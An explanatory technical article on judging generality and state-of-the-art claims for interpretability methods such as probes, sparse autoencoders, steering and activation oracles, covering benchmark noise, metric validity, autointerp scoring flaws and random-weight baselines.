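# How to assess generality and state-of-the-art claims for interpretability methods and training recipes

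## What the claims say and which methods they concern

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. For large language models, researchers mostly study activations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long vector of numbers called an activation. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers build tools that turn them into something usable, such as a yes or no, a handful of concepts, or an English sentence.

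Papers that introduce interpretability methods often claim that the method is the best available, that it works generally, or that it comes with a better training recipe. People rely on these claims when they choose a method for a research project or for a monitor in a live product. The claims are hard to check, partly because rankings can change within months and partly because there is often no agreed right answer to score against. Four methods recur in the recent disputes.

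### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles

A probe is a small classifier. It takes an activation $x$ and returns the probability that some property is present, for instance that the text is a request for help with a cyberattack. The linear version is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a learned offset, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training requires labelled examples. With $y = 1$ for texts that have the property and $y = 0$ for the rest, the researcher adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, which is largest for confident wrong answers.

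A method that scores each token also needs a rule for combining the scores across a text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, takes the highest token score. The simplest probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the token scores and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Averaging can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage in a long prompt.

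A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It takes an activation and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly simplified:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$

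$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 \qquad \text{(loss)}$$

The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each dictionary entry is a latent, with an activation value $z_j$ and a direction $d_j$. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the activation values, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

That penalty has the side effect of shrinking the values of latents that should be active. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore penalise the number of non-zero latents directly (the L0 norm). Their activation function, JumpReLU, zeroes every value below a learned threshold and leaves the others unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 80 to 320 latents active per token.

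Researchers hope that each direction matches one concept the model uses, but the loss doesn't enforce this. Trained latents come without labels, so somebody has to add them afterwards, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate each latent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) instead matched latents to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts.

Steering changes the model's output by editing activations while the model runs. The input is a prompt plus a chosen direction $w$, and the output is altered text. The basic edit is

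$$x' = x + \alpha w$$

with $\alpha$ as the strength. One common way to get $w$ is difference in means: average the activations over texts that contain a concept, and subtract the average over texts that do not. An SAE offers another way. Jørgensen and Hansen encode the activation, set one latent $f$ to a fixed value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ that the SAE made in the first place. Since the decoder is linear, most terms cancel and the result is $x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$. So clamping a latent is ordinary additive steering along the latent's direction, by an amount that varies from token to token.

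The fourth method, the activation oracle, is the most recent. It is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt that contains the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer they add one activation $v$ from the model under study at each placeholder:

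$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's own activation at that position, and the scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$. In one test, the model under study had learned to hint at a secret word without using it. The researchers injected its activations into the oracle, asked the oracle for the word, and checked the answer.

### Newest, best, general, better trained

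Authors and readers often treat four different claims as one. One of these is that a method is the newest, which concerns only its date, and a newer component can easily be worse. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the 2025 formula above with the injection formula from a 2026 method, Natural Language Autoencoders. Every such run on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B did significantly worse, though the team did not run a formal ablation (a controlled swap of one component).

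A state-of-the-art claim ranks a method, so it needs a list of competitors and a metric. Rajamanoharan and colleagues provide these fairly well. They claim the best reconstruction fidelity at a given sparsity level on activations of Gemma 2 9B, against rivals that include Gated and TopK SAEs. The claim is specific enough to test, and it clearly doesn't cover steering, which is a different task with a different metric. It omits the data, the training budget and the date. The date (July 2024) is probably the most important of these for someone who reads the claim today.

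A claim of generality is about the range of tasks a method works on. Karvonen and colleagues call their oracles general-purpose and support this with four auditing tasks unlike the training tasks. Their best oracles match or beat the best competing white-box methods (those that use a model's internals) on all four tasks, and the best competing methods of any kind on three. This is good evidence of transfer to those four tasks, but it doesn't mean the answers are reliable. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best competing interpretability method. Both numbers matter, because a word like "outperforms" conveys only that the oracle did better, not how often it was right.

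A claim about a better training recipe compares two versions of one method, so it can be true even if the method still performs worse than its competitors. Bauer and colleagues make this kind of claim. They trained each version of the oracle on exactly 50 million tokens, changed the recipe step by step, and repeated runs with several seeds where they had the computing power. The score on their own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance, but they call the capability improvements marginal and put more emphasis on the answers becoming less vague.

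Recipes also affect how methods rank. Wu and colleagues found in January 2025 that SAEs were not competitive at steering. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen used the same benchmark but chose and labelled latents differently and set the steering strength separately for each latent. Their SAEs still trailed plain prompting but came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning. The earlier result therefore partly reflected how the SAEs were used.

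None of the four claims is complete until its author has stated the task, metric, rivals, models, data, budget and date. Take the sentence "our method is state of the art and generalises". No experiment could contradict it, since any bad result can count as the wrong task or an unfair comparison. A testable version, for an imaginary probe with invented numbers, might run:

> As of October 2026, our probe misses fewer requests for cyberattacks than a linear probe or a prompted language model when each method flags at most 1% of harmless requests. We trained both probes on the same 10,000 short prompts, gave all three methods equal tuning time, and averaged the results over ten seeds. The methods rank in the same order on models A and B, and on prompts of more than 50,000 tokens, a length we didn't use in training or tuning.

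This claim is longer and much less impressive, but specific results could show that it is wrong. If the prompted model misses fewer attacks at the same false positive rate, the ranking is wrong. If the advantage disappears on long prompts, the ranking still holds for short prompts, but the claim that it generalizes across prompt lengths is false.

### Data splits, seeds and the missing answer key

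The phrase "neither training nor tuning" refers to a standard division of data. Researchers fit a method's weights on training data and use validation data to choose everything else, such as a threshold or a steering strength. Test data is for the final score, which is no longer a fair measure once anyone has made choices by looking at that data. Wu and colleagues apply this rule on a small scale. For each concept, they pick the steering strength on half of ten instructions and report the score on the other half. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their procedure on one layer and seven Stack Exchange forums, and held out a second layer and four other forums.

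Testing on separate examples can catch memorisation, but it doesn't show generality if those examples are of the same kind as the training data, because they share its quirks. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on new kinds of data. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, set the thresholds on short prompts only, and used long prompts, existing jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks only in the test. They did this partly because training on long prompts takes a lot of compute, but the design also keeps the thresholds from fitting the test distribution.

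A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce different results, and Kramár and colleagues found enough variation among probes that they recommend training many and keeping a good one. This is legitimate if the probe is chosen using validation data. It becomes unfair if a new method is reported with the best of a hundred seeds and its rival is run with only one.

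For SAEs, the seed affects the explanation itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds. In one case, with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly qualifies this result. In its experiments, the features that recur across seeds carry most of the useful signal, and the unstable ones reflect low-dimensional structure that also recurs but that each SAE divides up differently.

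In ordinary classification, researchers can check which run is right against the labels. Probes also have labels, but a high score shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not whether the model uses it. Wu and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both point out that there is no list of the model's true features to compare an SAE with. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, such as how well the SAE reconstructs activations or how well a language model can describe its latents, as measurable stand-ins for what they care about.

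Steering has a similar gap. Wu and colleagues ask a language model to grade each output 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and then take the harmonic mean of the three grades. Fluent, relevant text with no trace of the concept gets grades of 0, 2 and 2, so its harmonic mean is 0, while its ordinary mean would be 1.33. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice, but another rule could produce a different ranking.

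Experimenters can check some of an activation oracle's answers directly, such as when they have planted a secret word and know what it is. For an open question, such as why a model is about to change its answer, they need a judge, and Bauer and colleagues warn that language-model judges are noisy on such answers. An oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and reason from that (text inversion), in which case a correct answer reveals little about the model's internal state.

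### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition and had sometimes produced illusory progress as a result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on that paper and argues that an interpretability claim must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and the interpretation still holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it states in advance what should happen under specified conditions, so that a failed prediction counts against the theory. This is the scientific meaning of "prediction"; in machine learning, the word means a model's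 output, such as a label.

Their running example shows what the third demand adds. Suppose a translation model turns "the doctor" into the masculine Spanish "el doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that drives the choice. In the training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. The claims "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects males" then fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Because more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two claims, the researcher needs a case where they predict different activations, such as a male who is not a doctor.

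Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standard. Two of these are concept bottleneck models, which make their decisions through concepts that experts have specified, and attention methods, which draw explanations from the weights a model uses to combine its tokens.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
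| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family passes on all three. These are a position paper's judgements, not measurements, and at least the one on SAEs deserves a closer look. Lee and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose as showing that an SAE's concepts depend on its training data, but that experiment held the data fixed and varied the seed. If anything, this strengthens the case against reproducibility. However, Gerasimov and colleagues' finding suggests that the "No" applies more clearly to individual latents than to the subspaces they span.

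Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem starts a step earlier, because researchers have developed methods faster than they have defined their terms. The field has no consensus on what an explanation is, and researchers who claim to extract concepts have no precise meaning for "concept". An SAE's designer must pick a sparsity level, an activation function and an architecture, and no formal account connects those choices to what the resulting latents explain. The paper's checklist includes a precise objective and the existence of an experiment that could refute the main claim. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want a pause on new methods, and they mainly criticize methods that are claimed to be useful to somebody, not research on model internals for its own sake.

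Deep learning also ran ahead of its theory and did very well, but Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that it had a clear empirical signal, rising accuracy, and that explainability has none. This seems right for SAEs, where the proxies are in dispute. It seems too strong for probes that detect attacks, since Kramár and colleagues have a set of labelled attacks and can count how many each probe misses.

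## How large a difference in benchmark scores must be

Proxy metrics influence which SAE designs other researchers adopt, even though people dispute what the metrics measure. Suppose a new SAE scores 0.81 on a benchmark where the old one scored 0.80. The first question to settle is whether the new SAE would score higher again if someone repeated the measurement, which is a simpler question than whether the benchmark captures the right quality.

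The standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is SAEBench, a public suite of proxy metrics from 2025 that can be run on any SAE. Chanin (2026), a SAEBench co-author, audited six of these metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin first checked that the suite's published results could be reproduced, and eight of the nine scores compared came within 0.012 of the published values.

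### What the six metrics compute

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a yes-or-no property of a text, such as whether it is in French. The $k$ latents most informative about the property are selected, and a linear probe is trained on only those. The score is the probe's accuracy on test texts, so a high score at $k = 1$ means that a single latent nearly captures the property. The original version uses five datasets. A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses the penalty on large probe weights by cross-validation (trying each value on several splits of the training data).

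In Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), the researcher trains a probe to recognise a profession on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male, so the probe can rely on gender instead. The researcher then zeroes the $N$ latents most associated with gender. This can narrow the accuracy gap between the biased probe and one trained on unbiased data, and the score is the share of that gap it closes.

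Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a probe for each of four professions. For one profession, it finds the $N$ latents whose removal most damages that profession's probe, and zeroes them. The score is the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three probes. SCR and TPP each use two datasets, and SAEBench reports both metrics for values of $N$ from 2 to 500. Chanin treats $N = 10$ as the canonical setting. "TPP top-50" means TPP with $N = 50$.

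Autointerp (automated interpretability) scores written descriptions of latents. One language model describes each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents based on the texts that activate it most. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent, and the score is how often its predictions are correct.

RAVEL tests whether latents can be used to change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For example, removing some latents should change the country the model gives for a city but not the language. The "cause" score measures the intended change, "isolation" measures whether the other facts stay the same, and "disentangle" appears to be the average of the two. Chanin's appendix describes isolation as the combined score, but the reported means suggest that disentangle is, since its mean of 0.706 is exactly halfway between the other two, 0.676 and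 0.736.

### The minimum reliable difference

All six metrics involve some random choices, such as which latents to describe. Chanin measured the resulting noise by running each metric with five different seeds on the same public SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and is on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Because the SAE never changed, any spread in its scores had to come from the metric.

The spread determines how large a gap between two SAEs must be to be distinguishable from noise. Suppose somebody runs a metric once on SAE A and once on SAE B, and the noise in each score has variance $\sigma^2$. If the two runs are independent, their variances add, so the difference $\Delta$ has variance $2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ is known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2} \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ only 5% of the time.

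But nobody knows $\sigma$ exactly. Five runs give an estimate $s$, and a rough one: the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. Statisticians handle this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the $t$ distribution, which depends on the number of runs minus one. For five runs it is 2.776, so the minimum reliable difference is

$$|\Delta|^* = t \times s \times \sqrt{2} \approx 2.776 \times 1.414 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

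For TPP top-50, $s$ is 0.021 and the threshold is 0.083. The SAE's average score on this metric was 0.094, so a competing method would need to score almost twice as high for a single run of each to distinguish them. For sae-probes at $k = 5$, $s$ is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008, which is 1% of the average score of 0.800.

| Metric | Mean of five runs | $s$ | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
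| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

(Chanin computed the thresholds before rounding $s$, so some differ slightly from 3.93 times the value shown.)

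Whether the difference between 0.81 and 0.80 is large enough depends on the metric. It is just large enough on sae-probes at $k = 5$, too small on autointerp, and far too small on sparse probing at $k = 1$.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the formula becomes $t \times s \times \sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ now has $2S - 2$ degrees of freedom. The threshold is then about $2.27\,s$ for three runs each and $1.46\,s$ for five. Chanin's appendix has roughly $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, but these don't follow from its formula, and using them would count too many chance differences as real. On TPP top-50, five runs of each SAE would lower the threshold from 0.083 to about 0.031.

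The thresholds also depend on the SAE. Chanin repeated the exercise on three other public SAEs and says $s$ varies by up to about a factor of two. It varies much more for SCR top-500, where $s$ was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. Recomputing $s$ for the SAE in question is safer than copying a threshold from the table. The 5% error rate also applies to only one comparison, so somebody who tests ten equally good variants and reports the largest gap will exceed the threshold much more often.

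### Scores that fall as training proceeds

A low-noise metric can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin's second test therefore tracked scores during training, on the assumption that a good metric should generally rise as an SAE learns. It used four SAEs, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, with 28 checkpoints each. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest latent values in each batch, an average of $k$ per token. The other two were Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary so that each can reconstruct activations by itself. Each type had one SAE with $k = 50$ and one with $k = 100$.

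Reconstruction error, both kinds of probing, autointerp and RAVEL disentangle all improved during training. TPP improved for small $N$, but both TPP and SCR got worse on all four SAEs at $N = 50$ and above. On the two BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even at the canonical $N = 10$, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. The steeper slope amounts to a drop of about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens that the fitted line covers. That is roughly three times the minimum reliable difference for SCR top-10, so anyone who tuned a training recipe by this score would conclude that they should train less.

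The curves show that a partly trained SAE can outscore a fully trained one. Chanin goes a little too far in reading the decline as implying, absurdly, that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, and in a separate check an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics at $N = 10$. Long training could conceivably make an SAE worse at isolating a single attribute, because the loss never rewards that directly. We can't tell from the training curves whether it does, but data with a known answer can help.

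The same checkpoints show how well each metric separates four SAEs that Chanin deliberately made very different. A metric's separation is the spread between the SAEs' average scores divided by how much each SAE's score varies from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, 1.8 for autointerp and 0.7 for RAVEL isolation. When the ratio is near 1, which SAE scores highest depends largely on the checkpoint evaluated.

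### Correlation with known quality

Since a real model's true features are unknown, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, an artificial source of activations he helped build. Each activation is a sum of a few of 16,384 known directions, with random sizes, plus a constant offset. To resemble a language model, the benchmark makes some features much more common than others and arranges many in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is.

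The test used 35 SAEs, covering five architectures at seven sparsity levels. Each had 4,096 latents, enough to represent only about the 4,096 most common features. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its directions one to one with the true feature directions and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. A rank correlation then compares the SAEs' ranking on a proxy metric with their ranking by true quality. A value of +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

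| Metric, on features the SAEs had room for | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At its canonical setting, TPP showed no correlation with true quality. The correlation was stronger at large $N$, but it was stronger still (+0.75 and +0.71) when the test used features that the SAEs had no room for. A good metric should show no correlation in that case, so TPP seems to reflect something other than how well the SAE has learned its features.

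SCR at $N = 500$ tended to rank better SAEs lower. At $N = 10$ its correlation with SAE quality was respectable, so Chanin's advice to drop the metric is hardest to justify there. One argument for the advice is that the correlation at $N = 10$ varied across three altered versions of the synthetic data source, at +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. These estimates are very rough, though, because each used only five trained SAEs and one seed. A stronger argument is that 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions. Together with the fall in score during training, that seems enough to justify avoiding SCR.

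Sparse probing did best, but its scores hit a ceiling. At $k = 16$, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 accuracy on single features, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test could not cover autointerp, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. The case for sae-probes as the most reliable metric is therefore based on its low noise, its ability to separate SAEs, and its resemblance to sparse probing.

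The low-noise metrics also miss one kind of damage completely. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public SAE, so that each latent kept its activation values but got another latent's direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp stayed almost exactly the same, because these metrics depend only on the latents' activations. TPP and SCR fell to about zero, and RAVEL disentangle fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Steering requires correct decoder directions, and a high sae-probes score is not evidence that an SAE has them.

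### Two SAEs or two recipes

The minimum reliable difference applies to a comparison between two particular SAEs. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim, for instance that a new architecture or loss produces better SAEs in general. Rerunning the benchmark on one SAE can't show how much the score would change if the SAE were retrained with a new seed.

To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested portions of the dictionary each training step used (one to four). Each variant had three training seeds. With nine checkpoints per run, this gives 108 scores for each metric, whose variance has three parts:

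- $V_{\text{variant}}$, the variance between the average scores of the four variants
- $V_{\text{seed}}$, the variance between seeds of the same variant
- $V_{\text{snap}}$, the variance between checkpoints of the same run

The useful signal is the first part as a share of the total:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snap}}}$$

The share is above zero even for pure noise, so Chanin simulated 5,000 sets of random scores with the same layout. Fewer than one in a thousand had a share above 0.20. Only seven of the 34 real metrics exceeded 0.20: four measures of basic SAE performance such as reconstruction error (0.39 to 0.78), sae-probes at $k = 1$ and $k = 5$ (0.27 and 0.25), and RAVEL disentangle (0.25). Twelve others showed weak evidence of a difference, and fifteen showed none.

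In sparse probing at $k = 1$, the SAE variant accounted for 5% of the variance in scores and the training seed for 71%. A researcher who reran this benchmark many times on two SAEs could establish that one scores higher and still learn almost nothing about which variant to use.

On nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, a different variant ranked first with each of the three seeds. If all four variants were equally good and the winner were random, this would happen with probability $\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = 0.375$, or on about 13 of 34 unrelated metrics. Chanin therefore offers the count only as an illustration.

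The variants may well be close in the qualities users care about, but they are not equal in every respect, because their order by reconstruction error was the same on all three seeds. The variance split also slightly penalizes metrics that improve during training, since it counts real improvement towards $V_{\text{snap}}$. Neither point justifies declaring a winner from one run per variant.

Metrics can differ on which variant is better even when each result is repeatable. On all three seeds, the variant with one nested portion had better reconstruction error, while the variant with two scored better on sae-probes at $k = 5$. The metrics' rankings were moderately correlated for the four very different SAEs (an average rank correlation of 0.44) and almost uncorrelated for these four similar ones (0.08).

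For a claim about a recipe, $s$ should be the standard deviation across training seeds. With three seeds per recipe, the average scores need to differ by about $2.27\,s$. Training several seeds takes much more compute than rerunning a benchmark. Each small Matryoshka SAE took about three hours on one high-end GPU, and each longer run took about twelve, so Chanin trained the longer ones with only one seed.

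### How the pipeline moves explanation scores

Autointerp scores seemed fairly stable in Chanin's reruns, with a threshold of 0.016. That threshold applies to an average over 1,000 latents, with the same texts and language models in every run. Two papers may not have made the same choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) studies what happens when these choices change.

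The study covered four ways to score a description. In simulation, a language model predicts how strongly the latent will activate, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model picks out the texts that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that express the described concept.

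The team used SAEs on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 latents per condition. They changed one thing at a time: the text collection (four, from general web text to code), the random draw of ten example texts from the 100 that activate the latent most (five draws), the model that writes the description (two), and the wording of the description (three paraphrases). They separately compared three SAE architectures. The scoring model stayed the same throughout.

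To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

It is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the condition changes, and around 0 if a latent's score in one condition says nothing about its score in another. The team counts anything under 0.5 as poor. The results for Pythia-160M were:

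| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Wording had little effect on scores except in fuzzing, but the choice of texts had a large effect. For one latent, five draws of examples led to nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Agreement between descriptions therefore doesn't show that the scores are stable. The choice of texts also makes lists of the "most interpretable" latents unreliable. Under simulation, detection and purity, the top ten latents from different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict.

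Architecture explained little of the variance by comparison. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance and architecture for 2%, according to the paper's table (its text gives 59% for the draw). Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 46%.

These percentages need careful interpretation because they compare the combined effect of four pipeline choices with the effect of one architectural choice. It may also be reasonable for a latent for legal language to behave differently on computer code. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where there is less reason to expect a difference. The study is most convincing as a warning against comparing scores across papers. Running two SAEs through the same pipeline on the same texts avoids part of this problem.

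van der Ben and colleagues also say that average scores stay stable across most conditions, and for detection this is true. Its average on Pythia-160M was between 0.611 and 0.629 in all five draws. For simulation, the five averages were 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124. Putting these into Chanin's formula gives a minimum reliable difference of about 0.94, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.026 for detection.

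The simulation result is odd because bad luck with individual latents should mostly cancel out over more than 200 of them. Something common to a whole draw probably shifted, possibly because of the held-out texts or a fault in the study's own pipeline. Other simulation pipelines may not be this noisy, but the only way to find out is to repeat the draw, as the team recommends. The team also asks papers to report the text collection, how they sampled examples, the number of draws, the describing model and at least one measure of stability.

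### High scores without reading the explanation

Repeating a measurement can't expose an error that occurs every time. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such an error in how some popular pipelines build test items. In October 2026, Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents of a GPT-2 small SAE on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing latents and their descriptions.

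In these runs, each positive item is a 17-token window that the pipeline cuts around the point where the latent is most active. The peak is therefore on the ninth token in 91.3% of positive items, and that token is usually marked. In negative items, the ninth token is rarely marked. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the description, achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative items, so guessing gives 0.5.

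Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the marks on negative items were instead in random places, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. A second rule, which only counts marks, doesn't depend on this guess and scored 0.969. Negative items carry 3.6 marks on average and positive items 1.9.

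Other pipelines had different flaws. Delphi, an open-source tool for generating and scoring descriptions, always marks the same position in its negative items, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. In OpenAI's 2023 data for simulation, the five texts that activate a neuron most come first in the file. Predicting activity on only those five gave a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. However, Chen thought of this rule only after seeing the data. SAEBench's autointerp shows texts without marks, so the rules about marks don't apply to it.

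This evidence does not prove that the language models exploited the flaw. GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts in OpenAI's file. In the Neuronpedia runs, each model was tested on only 16 items where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer, and the models got most of these right. Chen also ran a preregistered test of whether the flaw changes which latents look well explained. For 49 latents, simulation scores on the stored windows and on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.732. The test did not show that the flaw reorders latents, but with one scoring model and 49 latents, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

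Chen trained a small network on the stored windows to predict which tokens would activate a latent. The same network without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the version with them, so most of what the network learned didn't require descriptions.

To remedy the position problem, Chen cut windows from ordinary text at random offsets, and the best rule based on a fixed position then had a correlation of only 0.015. On these windows, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. Chen also proposes drawing the marks on negative items from the same distribution as those on positive items, but has not yet built such a test.

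Chen mainly recommends reporting, next to every score, the best result a rule can get on the same items without the description. Jev's correlation of 0.331 is modest, but it is good evidence that the descriptions helped, because the alternatives scored near zero. The 0.838 on Neuronpedia's items is much weaker evidence, because simply counting marks scored higher.

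## Random baselines and data with known answers

Chen's rules got high scores without using the descriptions that the scores are supposed to rate. A researcher can test the SAE in a similar way by replacing one component with random values, keeping everything else the same, and running the benchmark again. If the score barely drops, a high score is not evidence that the component has learned anything.

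Researchers call this a null test, and it supports a narrower conclusion than people sometimes draw. If a trained SAE and a half-random one both score 0.72, the trained one may still be much better in ways the benchmark misses. The conclusion also applies only to the randomized component (the SAE's encoder, its decoder or the underlying language model), because a score can depend heavily on one of these and not at all on another.

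### SAEs with partly random weights

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE's own components in three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps its directions at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, so chance determines which inputs each latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
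- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions, but only within a limit. After each training step, any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8 goes back to that limit.

The team trained these and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of web text, with the same hyperparameters. The activations came from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 with 160 active latents per token, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A value of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average activation.

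| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

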